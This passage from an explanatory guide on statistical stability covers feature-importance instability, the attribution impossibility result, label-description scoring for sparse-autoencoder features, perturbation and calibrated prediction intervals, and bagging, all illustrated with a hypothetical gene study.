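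The gene group could reasonably start with ESCV, then test its gene list by drawing several hundred random halves of the patients and counting how often each gene reappears. It should choose the penalty again for each half, because ESCV's choice depends on the data and on how the program happens to divide the patients into folds. Keeping the original penalty would hide this variation.

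## Testing whether feature-importance explanations are stable

If the gene group interprets a random forest or a neural network instead of a Lasso, a separate scoring method ranks the genes. The ranking can then change because the data changed, because training went differently, or because the scoring method uses random numbers.

### Running the check

Before any fitting, the group sets aside some patients on whom it will compare the refits. For each perturbation it then takes these steps:

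1. Refit the model, repeating any gene filtering and tuning, and drop the refit if it fails the prediction check.
2. Predict the outcomes of the patients set aside.
3. Recompute every gene's importance on those same patients, and rank the genes.

It then compares every pair of refits by their rankings and by their predictions, and reports the two results side by side. When the predictions are stable but the rankings are not, the reason is often that correlated genes are replacing one another.

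Scoring every refit on the same patients removes a source of variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* trained 50 XGBoost models on breast-tumour data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. It counted a pair as unstable if the order of its two features reversed more than 10% of the time. There were 162 unstable pairs when each model had its own random split into training and test data, and 102 when all the models shared one split. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test data, but fixing the split also fixed the training data, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

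The group can easily measure the scoring method's own randomness by rerunning the method on a single fitted model. The same paper did this for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates importance by sampling. Across 20 reruns on one fixed neural network, 11% of the pairs were unstable, and using four times as many background samples reduced this to 4%. Across 20 separately trained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from training. If the reruns had disagreed as much as the networks did, the method would have needed more samples, and comparing the networks would have shown very little about the data.

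### A benchmark on 26 data sets

Gan and colleagues ran this kind of check on 13 classification and 13 regression data sets. The smallest had 71 samples with 4,088 genes each, and the largest had more than 52,000 blog posts. They took importance scores from linear models, decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and small neural networks. They explained the networks with several techniques, most of which trace the output back through the layers to the inputs. They also applied permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled) and Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, to several kinds of model.

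They refitted each method on 100 random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and tested it on the remaining 30%. They compared the top K features, with K from 1 to 30, using Jaccard similarity, average overlap and a version of Kendall's tau for top-K lists. Their main results use average overlap for the top ten.

Stability varied widely between methods and between data sets. In a DNase sequencing data set with more features than observations, permutation importance for a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Logistic regression with a squared penalty scored 0.22 on those data but 0.81 on a tumour gene-activity data set that also had more features than observations, so a method's stability on one data set is a poor guide to its stability on another. Random forests, scored either by built-in importance or by permutation, were the most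 stable on average, but no method was best on every data set, and simple models were not generally more stable than complex ones.

An analyst who finds one method far more stable than the rest, as in the DNase data, should check for tied importance scores. When there are thousands of features, shuffling one of them often leaves a forest's accuracy unchanged, so many features can score exactly zero. If the software lists tied features in column order, the same zero-scoring features may fill the lower places of the top ten in every refit.

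Different methods agreed poorly even on the same training data. In classification, most pairs of methods had an average overlap of 0.2 to 0.3, and pairs of tree-based methods reached about 0.4. A linear support vector machine (which separates classes with a flat boundary) and logistic regression predicted the same class for 91.7% of test cases, but their top-ten feature lists had an average overlap of only 0.34.

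Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods define importance differently. For example, *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that measures only what a feature adds beyond a few closely related ones. If two genes are exact copies, both score zero, whereas a method that splits credit between them might rank both highly.

### Are explanations less stable than predictions?

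Gan and colleagues conclude that they are, and the example of the two linear classifiers supports them. Their comparison across refits is harder to read, because the two kinds of stability are on different scales. For classification, they measure how mixed each test case's predicted classes are across the refits, using the entropy

$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of refits that predict class $k$. They turn this into a stability score by taking the exponential of its negative. With two classes, the score is 0.5 even if the prediction is a coin toss, and it can't go lower. The average overlap of two random top tens from 13,000 genes is almost zero. A higher number for predictions than for explanations could therefore arise from the formulas alone.

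The number of features matters too, since average overlap isn't corrected for chance. Two random rankings of 13 features score 0.42 on average at depth ten. Gan and colleagues found more stable explanations in regression than in classification, and named four data sets where linear and tree-based models did well. Three of the four have 13 features or fewer. On one of these, the wine data set, most methods scored about 0.9, which is well above chance but less impressive than the same score would be with thousands of genes.

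The gene group can avoid both problems by correcting each score for chance, so that 0 means random agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. It should also show the uncorrected values, since a doctor will want to know how many patients' predictions changed.

### Accuracy as a guide to stability

Gan and colleagues found little evidence that more accurate models have more stable explanations. For each data set, they plotted the methods' stability against their accuracy and fitted a line. After they corrected for the number of tests, the slope was significant in only four of the 26 data sets. One of those four had only 71 samples, and its slope was almost entirely due to the neural networks, which did poorly on both accuracy and stability. They also fitted a line for each method across data sets, and none of those slopes was significant.

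This is good evidence against choosing a method for its accuracy and assuming that its explanation is stable, but weaker evidence that accuracy and stability are unrelated. Each method's line was fitted to at most 13 data sets, many of the slopes were positive, and the correction for multiple tests made a moderate relationship hard to detect.

The study is also limited to tabular data, not images or text, and to global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set. For methods that explain single predictions, Gan and colleagues summed the scores over the training data. They also trained their classification networks for only two passes through the data, so the low stability of neural-network explanations may partly reflect unfinished training.

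### Cancer survival models

A more specialized test gave a different result on accuracy. Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, predicted survival from the activity of 2,000 genes, using 6,248 samples from 15 types of cancer. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times for each type, producing 50 neural networks per type. They explained every network with six methods and used Kuncheva's index to compare the top 100 genes.

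Permutation importance had a median index of about 0.02, which means that two networks' lists of 100 genes, chosen from 2,000, shared about seven. Two random lists would share five on average. DeepSHAP, which traces the difference between a network's output and its output for reference patients back to individual genes, was the most stable method overall. In lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, its median index was above 0.41, or about 44 shared genes out of 100. More than half of the list still changed between networks, even though their training data overlapped heavily.

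Zuo and colleagues attribute the failure of permutation importance to correlated genes. Shuffling one gene creates combinations of gene activity that no real patient has, and the network may respond to them erratically. There may also be a simpler cause. When 2,000 genes share the signal, shuffling one barely changes the network's ranking of patients by risk, so most scores are close to zero and noise determines which genes reach the top 100.

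Permutation importance was among the most stable methods when Gan and colleagues applied it to random forests. It did much worse with neural networks, both in their study and in that of Zuo and colleagues, who tested only one network design. A recommendation for or against an explanation method should therefore specify the kind of model.

In cancers where the networks predicted well, such as lower-grade glioma and uterine cancer, the more accurate ones also had more stable explanations, with rank correlations above 0.7. In several cancers where they predicted poorly, the relationship was weak or absent. These results don't contradict the benchmark, because Zuo and colleagues compared networks of one design, while Gan and colleagues compared a Lasso with a forest and a forest with a network. A forest can easily be more accurate than a Lasso and still give a less stable ranking.

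Zuo and colleagues propose using stability as a proxy for biological validity, because the more stable lists contained more genes that were individually associated with survival. In lower-grade glioma, DeepSHAP's lists typically had 96 such genes out of 100. But when a large share of all genes are associated with the outcome, as in the sepsis data, almost any list will score well on this measure. Zuo and colleagues also counted how often databases of cancer genes and drug targets supported the listed genes, and a method with only moderate stability ranked first.

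### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

Correlation causes trouble in all of these studies, and *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that part of the trouble is unavoidable. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in fitted model $f$. The paper defines three properties that people might want from a ranking:

- It is faithful to model $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
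- It is stable if it stays exactly the same whichever model training produces.
- It is complete if, for every two features, it puts one above the other, with no ties.

Suppose that training can produce a model $f$ in which gene A is more important than gene B, and another model $f'$ in which gene B is more important than gene A. No ranking can then have all three properties. The proof takes a few lines:

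1. A complete ranking has to choose an order for the two genes. Say that it puts A above B.
2. A stable ranking keeps this order for every model, including $f'$.
3. A ranking that is faithful to $f'$ has to put B above A, which contradicts step 2.

If the ranking puts B above A in step 1, the same contradiction arises with $f$. The argument applies to any importance score and any kind of model. But "stable" is much stricter here than elsewhere in the field, since a single reversal in a thousand runs violates it.

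The argument therefore depends entirely on the assumption that both $f$ and $f'$ exist. The paper calls this the Rashomon property and requires it for every pair of features within a correlated group. It justifies the assumption by symmetry. Suppose that swapping genes A and B would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, so that neither is more closely tied to the disease. Then exchanging the two genes' roles in any model that relies more on A produces a model that is exactly as accurate on average but relies more on B. If the training method treats the genes alike, it is equally likely to produce either model, so either gene is equally likely to rank above the other.

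That argument does not depend on correlation, since two uncorrelated genes with equal effects would also change places from one sample of patients to the next. Correlation matters because it makes each gene's score less certain, so that even genes with somewhat different effects can swap. The paper's own data show that ranking collinear features "reduces to a coin flip", as its summary puts it, only when the features also have similar importance. In the breast-tumour data, one measure of tumour perimeter and one of area had a correlation of 0.98 and reversed order 48% of the time. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never came close to swapping, because age contributed about three times as much.

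### What escapes the result

Completeness is the easiest property to give up. The group can report that genes A and B are tied, or report the combined importance of a whole set of correlated genes and say that the order within the set is unreliable. The paper recommends a statement like this, with an estimate of how often the order reverses. Very little is lost when the genes are interchangeable, because another training run could easily have given the opposite order.

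Averaging the importance scores of many models gives a similar result. If two genes are interchangeable, their average scores approach the same value as the number of models grows. But the averages will almost never be exactly equal, so someone still has to decide when a gap is too small to justify ranking one above the other. Convergence can also be slow. For the perimeter and area measurements, averages over 25 models still reversed order about 30% of the time.

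A hospital that only wants to explain one deployed model can use a feature-importance ranking that isn't stable, but it shouldn't publish that ranking as a finding about the disease.

Giving up faithfulness means ranking features in the same order for every model. For interchangeable genes, that order will be wrong for half of the models, so this option is hard to recommend.

The result doesn't apply if a method always returns the same model, as XGBoost does without random sampling, or favours certain features by design. But a deterministic method guarantees a stable ranking only while the data stay fixed. In the paper, 45 pairs of features were still unstable across 50 models trained with a fixed seed on different 80% subsets of the breast-tumour data.

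### How common reversals are

To find out how often reversals happen in practice, the paper surveyed 77 public data sets. It trained 20 XGBoost models on each, using different seeds, and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A data set counted as unstable if at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%).

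| Number of features | Data sets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| All | 77 | 52 (68%) |

In the survey, a data set counts if just one pair of features qualifies, even if the two rank 80th and 81st. The survey therefore didn't measure how often the most important feature changes, although the paper's introduction says this happens in 68% of the data sets. A data set with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, any of which might qualify, and that probably explains much of the jump from 35% to 93%.

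The paper also calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss an unstable pair. It gives the chance of detecting one as 60% in one passage and 32% in another. Both figures follow if a pair's minority order truly occurs 10% of the time. That order then has a 61% chance of appearing in at least two of 20 models and a 32% chance of appearing in at least three. The survey's rule requires three, so 32% is the right figure.

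But it applies to a single pair, and the survey could also count data sets that it shouldn't. If a pair's minority order occurs only 5% of the time, that order still has about an 8% chance of appearing in three or more models. If a data set had 20 such pairs, and they behaved independently, the chance of this happening for at least one pair would be 79%. The true share could be higher or lower than 68%. The survey does show that reversals somewhere in the ranking are common, and an analyst with 20 or more features should expect to find some.

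### Explanations of single predictions

Local explanations, which cover one prediction (such as why a bank refused a particular loan), can also be unstable. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that for 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given would change depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) introduces a local method for random forests and other tree-based models that is meant to vary less. A decision tree gives the same predictions as a linear regression whose inputs are the tree's splits. The method builds on this regression by adding each feature's original value to the inputs. It fits the regression with a penalty on the weights, using both the rows the tree was trained on and the rows it left out. A gene's score for a patient is the part of the regression's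 prediction that comes from that gene, averaged over the trees.

To test consistency, Liang and colleagues trained five random forests with different seeds on each of 12 data sets. For each observation, they listed the top 10% of features under each forest and counted the different features across the five lists. With 30 features, the count would be three if the lists were identical and 15 if no two lists shared a feature. They ranked four methods by this count, with 1 as the most consistent, and averaged the ranks over the data sets. The figures here are for forests with at least five observations in each leaf.

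| Method | Top 10% of features | Top 20% of features |
|---|---|---|
| Local MDI+ | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| TreeSHAP | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| LIME | 2.92 | 2.83 |
| Local MDI | 3.58 | 3.25 |

TreeSHAP is SHAP for tree-based models, LIME fits a simple linear model to predictions for altered copies of the case, and Local MDI is an older method that uses only the tree's splits. Local MDI+ came first on all 12 data sets for the top 20% of features, and did equally well with gradient boosting. When the parts of Local MDI+ were added one at a time, most of the improvement came from adding the original feature values, probably because these values stay the same when a new seed moves the splits.

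Average ranks show which method was most consistent, but not by how much. The paper's headline 10% gain is in predictive performance when a model keeps only the selected features. The test varied only the seed, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would be stable with data from other patients. Because the penalized regression no longer reproduces the tree's predictions exactly, some of the added stability may come from describing a smoother model than the one in use. Before relying on the method, an analyst should check that the regression's predictions stay close to the forest's.

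### Descriptions of features inside language models

The same kind of check applies to explanations of what happens inside a language model. There, a "feature" is a pattern in the model's internal activity, which researchers extract with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. For example, a feature might be active mainly on text about legal contracts. Since there can be millions of features, researchers use one language model to describe each feature from example texts. Another scores the description by using it to predict where the feature is active. Researchers use the scores to compare autoencoder designs and pick features for closer study.

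van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores depend on arbitrary choices in this process. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of example texts, the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description.

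Average scores changed little, but the scores of individual features changed a lot. For Pythia, the average "detection" score, which measures how well a description picks out the passages that activate a feature, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources. The table shows the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that the change made no difference, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly below zero. The "simulation" score measures how well a description predicts activity word by word. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

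| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Text source | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

The random draw and the text source mattered most, and rewording mattered least. After a new draw from the same source, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random sets would, or less. After rewording, the overlap on Apertus was more than 40 times the chance level. A third score, which judges whether marked words fit the description, was unreliable under every change, even rewording. The descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when the scores changed, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the instability.

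A researcher who wants an autoencoder's average score might accept this, but one who wants to study or manipulate the ten best-described features can't. Comparing designs by their average scores also requires care. For Pythia's simulation score, the random draw accounted for 59% of the total variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several random draws, and treating the top features with caution unless their overlap is at least twice the chance level. That bar is very low. With 250 features, two lists of ten that have a single feature in common already overlap about 2.5 times as much as random lists do on average, so they would pass.

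The ranking should stay the same when a new sample comes from the same source, but it may reasonably change when the source changes. For example, a feature that responds to legal language will be easy to describe from court records but may hardly appear in computer code. Of the Pythia features, 258 were active at least once in the sample from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, but only 215 were active in the sample from Wikipedia. A feature may rank lower on Wikipedia because Wikipedia contains less of the text it responds to.

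Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this can't be the full explanation, because the top ten also changed between the Pile and C4, which they regard as two sources of general web text. The overlap was 0.68 times the chance level. Their point is reasonable, but the Pile also contains academic papers and code, so it is less similar to C4 than they assume. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the source, because changing the source means drawing new examples, and a new draw alone was enough to change the top ten substantially. To find out whether the source matters, a researcher would have to draw several samples from each one and check whether the rankings differ more between sources than within them.

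## Reporting the result and responding to instability

After the gene group finishes its refits, it has to summarize several hundred answers in a form that readers can judge. If the answers disagree, it also has to decide what it can still claim.

### From refits to a perturbation interval

Yu and Kumbier give a procedure for this with four steps:

1. Formulate the problem. Turn the scientific question into a prediction task, then choose the target, the perturbations, the accuracy measure and the stability measure, with a reason for each.
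2. Screen the models by prediction, and drop any whose error is above the threshold.
3. Compute the target for every remaining model on every perturbed data set.
4. Summarize the values. For a single number, they suggest the 10th and 90th percentiles or a plot.

The range between the two percentiles is the perturbation interval. Suppose the target is the rise in error, in percentage points, when the group shuffles gene A's values among held-out patients. It fits three methods to 100 subsets each, with these invented results:

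| Fits | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| Lasso | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Random forest | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| All 300 | 1.3 to 4.2 |

All three methods rely on gene A, but to different degrees, and those differences account for most of the width of the pooled interval. Like pooled selection frequencies, the pooled interval also depends on how many fits each method contributes, so the group should report the separate rows too.

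A 90% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 90% of repeated studies, provided its assumptions hold. A perturbation interval has no such guarantee. The 10th and 90th percentiles enclose 80% of the group's own fits, but that doesn't mean they have an 80% chance of enclosing the truth. If the subsets each contain 180 of the 200 patients, the fits will vary much less than fits from new studies would. Yu and Kumbier accept that the interval is only as reliable as the set of perturbations used to produce it, and they want independent reviewers and experts in the field to judge that set.

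### Calibrating intervals for predictions

For predictions, the analyst can check the intervals against actual outcomes and widen them if necessary. The Ames house prices showed the need for this, since refits agreed closely on prices that were often far from the real ones. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, refine a method from Yu and Barter's textbook. They pick the algorithm that predicts best on validation data and fit it to 1,000 bootstrap samples. About 370 of these samples leave out any given observation, so those fits can predict its outcome without having seen it. Let $m$ be the median of these predictions, and $l$ and $u$ their 5th and 95th percentiles. The calibrated interval is

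$$\left[\,m-\gamma(m-l),\;\; m+\gamma(u-m)\,\right]$$

The analyst chooses one multiplier $\gamma$ for the whole data set so that 90% of the observed outcomes fall inside their intervals. If $\gamma$ is 4, a house with a median prediction of $200,000 and percentiles of $190,000 and $215,000 gets an interval from $160,000 to $260,000. The interval is narrower for a house on which the fits agree more closely.

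The main alternative is conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the analyst fits a model to half of the data, measures its errors on the other half, and finds the distance that 90% of those errors don't exceed. Every new prediction then gets an interval that extends this distance on each side. If the old and new observations are exchangeable, these intervals contain at least 90% of new outcomes on average, however bad the model is.

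Agarwal and colleagues compared PCS-UQ with three conformal methods on 17 regression data sets of 768 to 53,940 observations. They held out 20% of each data set for testing, using ten random splits. Every method's average coverage was between 89% and 92%, close to the 90% target. The PCS-UQ intervals were 10% to 20% shorter on average than those of two conformal methods, and 5% shorter than those of the third, which also uses the bootstrap.

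The way algorithms were chosen complicates that comparison. For each conformal method, Agarwal and colleagues reported the learning algorithm with the shortest average intervals on the test data. This favours the conformal methods, because nobody could choose that way in practice. But each conformal method had to use the same algorithm for all 17 data sets, while PCS-UQ could use the best of its candidates for each data set. Some of the 5% advantage may come from this flexibility.

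The results for subgroups are more persuasive. In the Miami housing data, PCS-UQ reached its target coverage for both smaller and larger houses, while all three conformal methods fell short for the larger ones. When Agarwal and colleagues widened the PCS-UQ intervals by a fixed amount instead of multiplying their widths, coverage also fell short for houses above 2,850 square feet. PCS-UQ itself fell slightly short for a power plant on hot days. Multiplying works well if the fits disagree most where outcomes are hardest to predict, but it can't help much where the fits all agree and the outcome is very noisy.

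The method also does well at classification, where it gives a set of possible classes instead of an interval. On six tabular data sets, its sets were typically 23% to 34% smaller than those of three conformal methods. But refitting neural networks is slow. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, the full procedure took 350 minutes and gave an average of 3.7 classes per image, while the best conformal method took 2 minutes and gave 6.5. Most users would probably prefer to add random noise to the weights of one trained network, which took 3 minutes and gave 4.2.

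Agarwal and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee only for a modified version, which reserves separate data for choosing $\gamma$. Like the conformal guarantee, this guarantee requires exchangeability, so it wouldn't hold for patients at a new hospital whose population differs.

None of this calibrates an interval for a weight or an importance score, because nobody observes the true value. The experiments also kept one algorithm per data set and left out data cleaning. Keeping only the best algorithm gave the shortest intervals, which is a sensible reason to do so for forecasts. But the gene group needs to know whether its selection of genes depends on the algorithm, so it should keep several.

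### Comparing the result with a null hypothesis

PCS hypothesis testing compares the real result with results from data for which a null hypothesis holds. The analyst generates or selects this null data, computes perturbation intervals for both the real and null results, and judges whether the intervals are consistent. Shuffling the disease labels is a simple way to generate null data. Real data can also serve as the baseline, as in a study of gene regulation where Yu and Kumbier used inactive stretches of DNA to judge whether combinations of proteins appeared unusually often in active ones.

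They propose this partly because researchers now report p-values as small as $10^{-8}$ but rarely have enough data to estimate such small probabilities. In simulations with six kinds of data and 250 observations, their procedure separated real features from irrelevant ones at least as well as two standard approaches. This is evidence about how well the procedure ranks features, but it doesn't show that a nominal 5% error rate would really be 5%.

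### Finding the cause

If the target is unstable, the group should first change one choice at a time to find out which perturbation is responsible. Suppose two Lasso lists from different subsets share 4.1 of five genes on average, while a Lasso list and a forest list from the same subset share only 1.8. The choice of algorithm then seems to affect the list more than the choice of patients. Before concluding this, the group should repeat the comparison with random halves, which change the data more.

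| Cause | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Use more trees, or average over seeds |
| Choice of patients | Group correlated genes, average over fits, or recruit more patients |
| Data cleaning | Settle the disputed choices with people who know the data, or report both versions |
| Learning algorithm | Plot the relationship, since one method may be unable to represent it |
| Hospital | Limit the claim to the hospitals where it holds |

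When data cleaning causes the instability, Rewolinski and Yu advise analysts to make the cleaning choices carefully and document them. In a September 2025 lecture, Yu also listed adopting a standard cleaning protocol as a way to improve stability. Using one is reasonable if a clinician can explain why a particular interpretation of a blank entry is right. Otherwise, it makes everyone's results agree without making them more likely to be correct.

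### Narrowing the claim

Accurate models often agree on a weaker claim than the original. For example, they may disagree about the size of gene A's effect but all find that higher activity goes with more disease. Yu and Kumbier recommend interpreting only what the accurate models share, which they compare to Occam's razor. How strictly to apply this depends on the stage of the project. In her lecture, Yu suggested first keeping every finding that any accurate model supports, and later keeping only those that all or most of them support, or using a weighted average.

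If near-copies keep replacing one another, the report can present them as a group. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, describe two cases where grouping is natural: repeated measurements of the same protein, and genes from one pathway when the question is about pathways. The report should still show how the models divide importance within each group. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) measures this by dividing the standard deviation of a group's importance scores by their average. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.8. A value near 0 doesn't show that the genes are equally relevant, because some methods split importance evenly even when relevance differs.

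### Averaging over fits

Bagging means fitting a method to many random samples of the data and averaging the predictions. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) proves that this makes any method stable when one observation is removed, as long as its predictions stay within fixed limits. For predicted risks between 0 and 1, 200 patients and a very large number of random halves of the data, the root-mean-square change in a given prediction across the 200 possible removals is at most 3.5 percentage points. So at most 25 of the 200 patients could each shift that prediction by more than ten points if removed.

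Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, ask the same question about features. Another laboratory might not have measured one of the genes, so it is useful to know how much the predictions depend on any single one. They define feature instability as

$$\mathrm{FI}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}E\left[\left(f(x)-f^{-j}(x)\right)^2\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $f(x)$ is the prediction for a patient, and $f^{-j}(x)$ is the prediction after refitting without feature $j$. The expectation averages over the method's own randomness.

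In feature bagging, each fit uses a random fraction $q$ of the features. If predictions lie between $-M$ and $M$, the average of infinitely many fits satisfies

$$\mathrm{FI}\le\frac{M^2}{d-1}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For risks between 0 and 1, $M$ is 0.5, since subtracting 0.5 from every risk puts them all between -0.5 and 0.5 without changing the differences between them. With 100 genes and half of them in each fit, the root mean square change in a prediction from removing one gene is at most 5 percentage points. With a tenth of the genes in each fit, the limit is 1.7 percentage points. Coming close to these limits takes on the order of $d(1-q)/q$ fits, which is 100 when each fit uses half the genes and 900 when it uses a tenth.

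This guarantee averages over the genes, so the prediction can still depend heavily on one of them. Suppose every fit that includes gene A predicts a risk of 1, and every other fit predicts 0. If half of the fits include gene A, the average prediction is 0.5, and removing the gene lowers it to 0. Removing any of the other 99 genes makes no difference, so the bound still holds.

Random forests are harder to analyse because they draw new features at every split. Ma and Sun study a simplified forest that always splits at the midpoint of a feature's range, and they measure changes in the features used to reach a given patient's leaf. They show that drawing fewer features tightens the bound on instability, but the bound loosens rapidly as trees get deeper. For trees of depth two, the bound is below the instability of a single tree if each split considers fewer than about a quarter of the features.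 At depth five, the threshold falls to about 0.3% of the features. Ordinary forests use far deeper trees, so the theory doesn't explain much of their stability.

The experiments are more encouraging. Ma and Sun simulated forward selection, which adds one feature at a time to a linear model. The selection became more stable when they drew a random subset of features at each step and averaged the results, and smaller subsets helped more. The error in the estimated weights also fell.

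They then asked whether feature instability is related to overfitting, measured as how much worse a forest does on test data than on training data. On simulated data with ten features, six of which carried signal, instability to removing patients explained 23% of the variation in this gap across forest settings. Feature instability explained 55%, and the two together explained 68%. Adding any second variable raises the percentage explained, but feature instability also did better than random noise in all 320 control comparisons, which included four real data sets. These percentages don't show the direction of the relationship, so they aren't evidence that making a forest more stable would reduce overfitting.

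### What averaging costs

Averaging can give stable weights that are systematically too small. Ma and Sun show that, in a linear model with uncorrelated features, feature bagging multiplies each expected weight by $q$, the fraction of features included in each fit. If each fit includes half of the features, a gene with an estimated weight of 2 gets an average weight of 1, because its weight is zero in every fit that leaves it out.

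The average is also harder to read. Averaging the 200 models in the sepsis study would produce a model that uses 109 genes instead of ten. Rewolinski and Yu prefer one small decision tree to an average of several models for deciding which children need a CT scan, because doctors have to apply the rule quickly and explain it to patients. An average can also hide disagreement. If half of the fits give a patient a risk of 10% and the other half 90%, the average of 50% matches none of them, so the report should include the spread.

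Importance scores from several fits can be computed by scoring each fit and averaging the scores, or by averaging the predictions and scoring the combined model. The results usually differ. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) argues for scoring the combined model. Many importance scores measure how much the prediction error rises without a feature, so a model's mistakes distort them. Suppose the best possible prediction for a patient is 5, and two fits predict 4 and 6. Each has an avoidable squared error of 1. Averaging their predictions gives 5, which removes that error, while averaging their scores leaves it in place.

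Paillard and colleagues confirmed the advantage on standard benchmarks and on protein data from UK Biobank, though the size of the advantage depends on the importance measure. They aim for an accurate score, but a single score for the combined model doesn't show whether the individual fits agreed. The gene group can compute the combined model's score as its main estimate and the individual fits' scores to show the spread.

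### Iterative random forests

Some methods are designed to produce stable results from the start. Iterative random forests, from Basu and colleagues, are used to find interactions, which are combinations of features that matter together. An ordinary random forest may use such a combination in many trees, but in so many different forms that it is hard to find.

1. Fit a random forest and compute each feature's importance. Then fit another forest that considers the important features more often when it chooses a split, and repeat this several times.
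2. In the last forest, list the features on each observation's path through each tree. Draw several observations from one class at random and keep only the features that all their lists share. Combinations that survive many such draws are candidates.
3. Repeat the last forest and the search on bootstrap samples. A combination's stability score is the share of samples in which it reappears.

Basu and colleagues used this to predict which stretches of fruit-fly DNA switch genes on in the early embryo. They had 7,809 stretches and held out half. The features included measurements of where 23 regulatory proteins bind. With a single forest, no combination of three features had a stability score above 0.5. After five rounds, nine combinations did, and accuracy on the held-out DNA was about the same. Earlier work had reported physical interactions for 80% of the 20 protein pairs that scored above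 0.5.

That is good evidence, although it would be stronger if it were compared with the share of all 253 possible pairs that earlier work had reported. The scores probably overstate stability. The method learns which features to favour from the full data set and then favours the same ones in every bootstrap sample, so a feature that looked important by luck has an advantage in all of them. Repeating every round within each sample would be a fairer test. Basu and colleagues also used only 10 to 30 samples, and with 20, a score of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11.

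Experiments provide a better test than another bootstrap because they can show that a stable finding is biologically wrong. In her lecture, Yu reported that a later method from the same family recommended genes for a heart disease, and that four of five follow-up gene-silencing experiments succeeded, though five is a small number.

### More data, or no conclusion

Adding patients helps when the instability comes from the choice of patients. For example, if studies of 200 patients would select the gene 84% of the time, studies of 400 would select it about 99% of the time. More patients of the same kind won't resolve a disagreement between a straight line and a curve. They are also a slow way to separate genes that are near-copies, and an experiment that changes only one of those genes would be far more informative.

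Sometimes the group should draw no conclusion about the genes. It can still publish a model that predicts well and state that the data don't determine which genes matter. This would keep other laboratories from following up an arbitrary list of genes.

### Searching for a stable target

Trying one target after another until something looks stable makes a false finding likely. If each target has an independent 10% chance of looking stable by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. More resampling won't reveal the problem, because a chance pattern in the original 200 patients will tend to reappear in samples drawn from those same patients.

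Held-out patients can reveal it because they didn't contribute to the pattern, so Yu and Kumbier recommend testing new targets on them. In the example, one target chosen in advance has only a 10% chance of passing by luck again. If the group tries all ten on the held-out patients and reports the best, the chance returns to 65%.

However, setting aside 60 of 200 patients weakens the original search, and 60 may be too few to confirm a modest effect, so a failed test doesn't prove that the pattern was false. Patients from the same hospital may also share its measurement errors. Collecting new data is better when a new target matters enough to justify the expense.

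### A model report

A report on the gene study could fit on one page. The results here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which genes' activity is associated with the disease in this hospital's patients? |
| Data | 200 patients and 5,000 genes; 60 patients set aside before any analysis |
| Target | The five highest-ranked genes, chosen from all 5,000 in every refit |
| Data perturbations | 100 random halves of the 140 training patients, each with two ways of normalizing the measurements |
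| Models | Lasso, random forest and gradient boosting, tuned again in every refit |
| Prediction check | Cross-validated error below the clinical score's 15% and within four points of the best model; errors of 14%, 11% and 10%, so all three pass |
| Measure, fixed in advance | The share of lists that include a gene, with a pass mark of 80% for every method and normalization |
| Gene A | Lasso 93%, forest 98%, boosting 97% |
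| Gene B | Lasso 55%, forest 96%, boosting 95% |
| Genes C and D (correlation 0.97) | Each in 45% to 52% of lists; at least one of them in 91% to 95% |
| Other genes | None above 20% for any method |
| Effect of normalization | No frequency changes by more than four points |
| Shuffled disease labels | No gene above 60% in 100 repeats of the whole check |
| Change made after seeing the results | Treating C and D as a pair |
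| Test of that change | In the 60 held-out patients, the pair's average activity is 0.9 standard deviations higher in those with the disease (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4) |
| Not tested | Other hospitals, repeated measurements, cause and effect |

The group could then write in its abstract that gene A and at least one of genes C and D are associated with the disease at this hospital. It would list gene B as a candidate that only the tree-based methods support and would drop the word "drivers".

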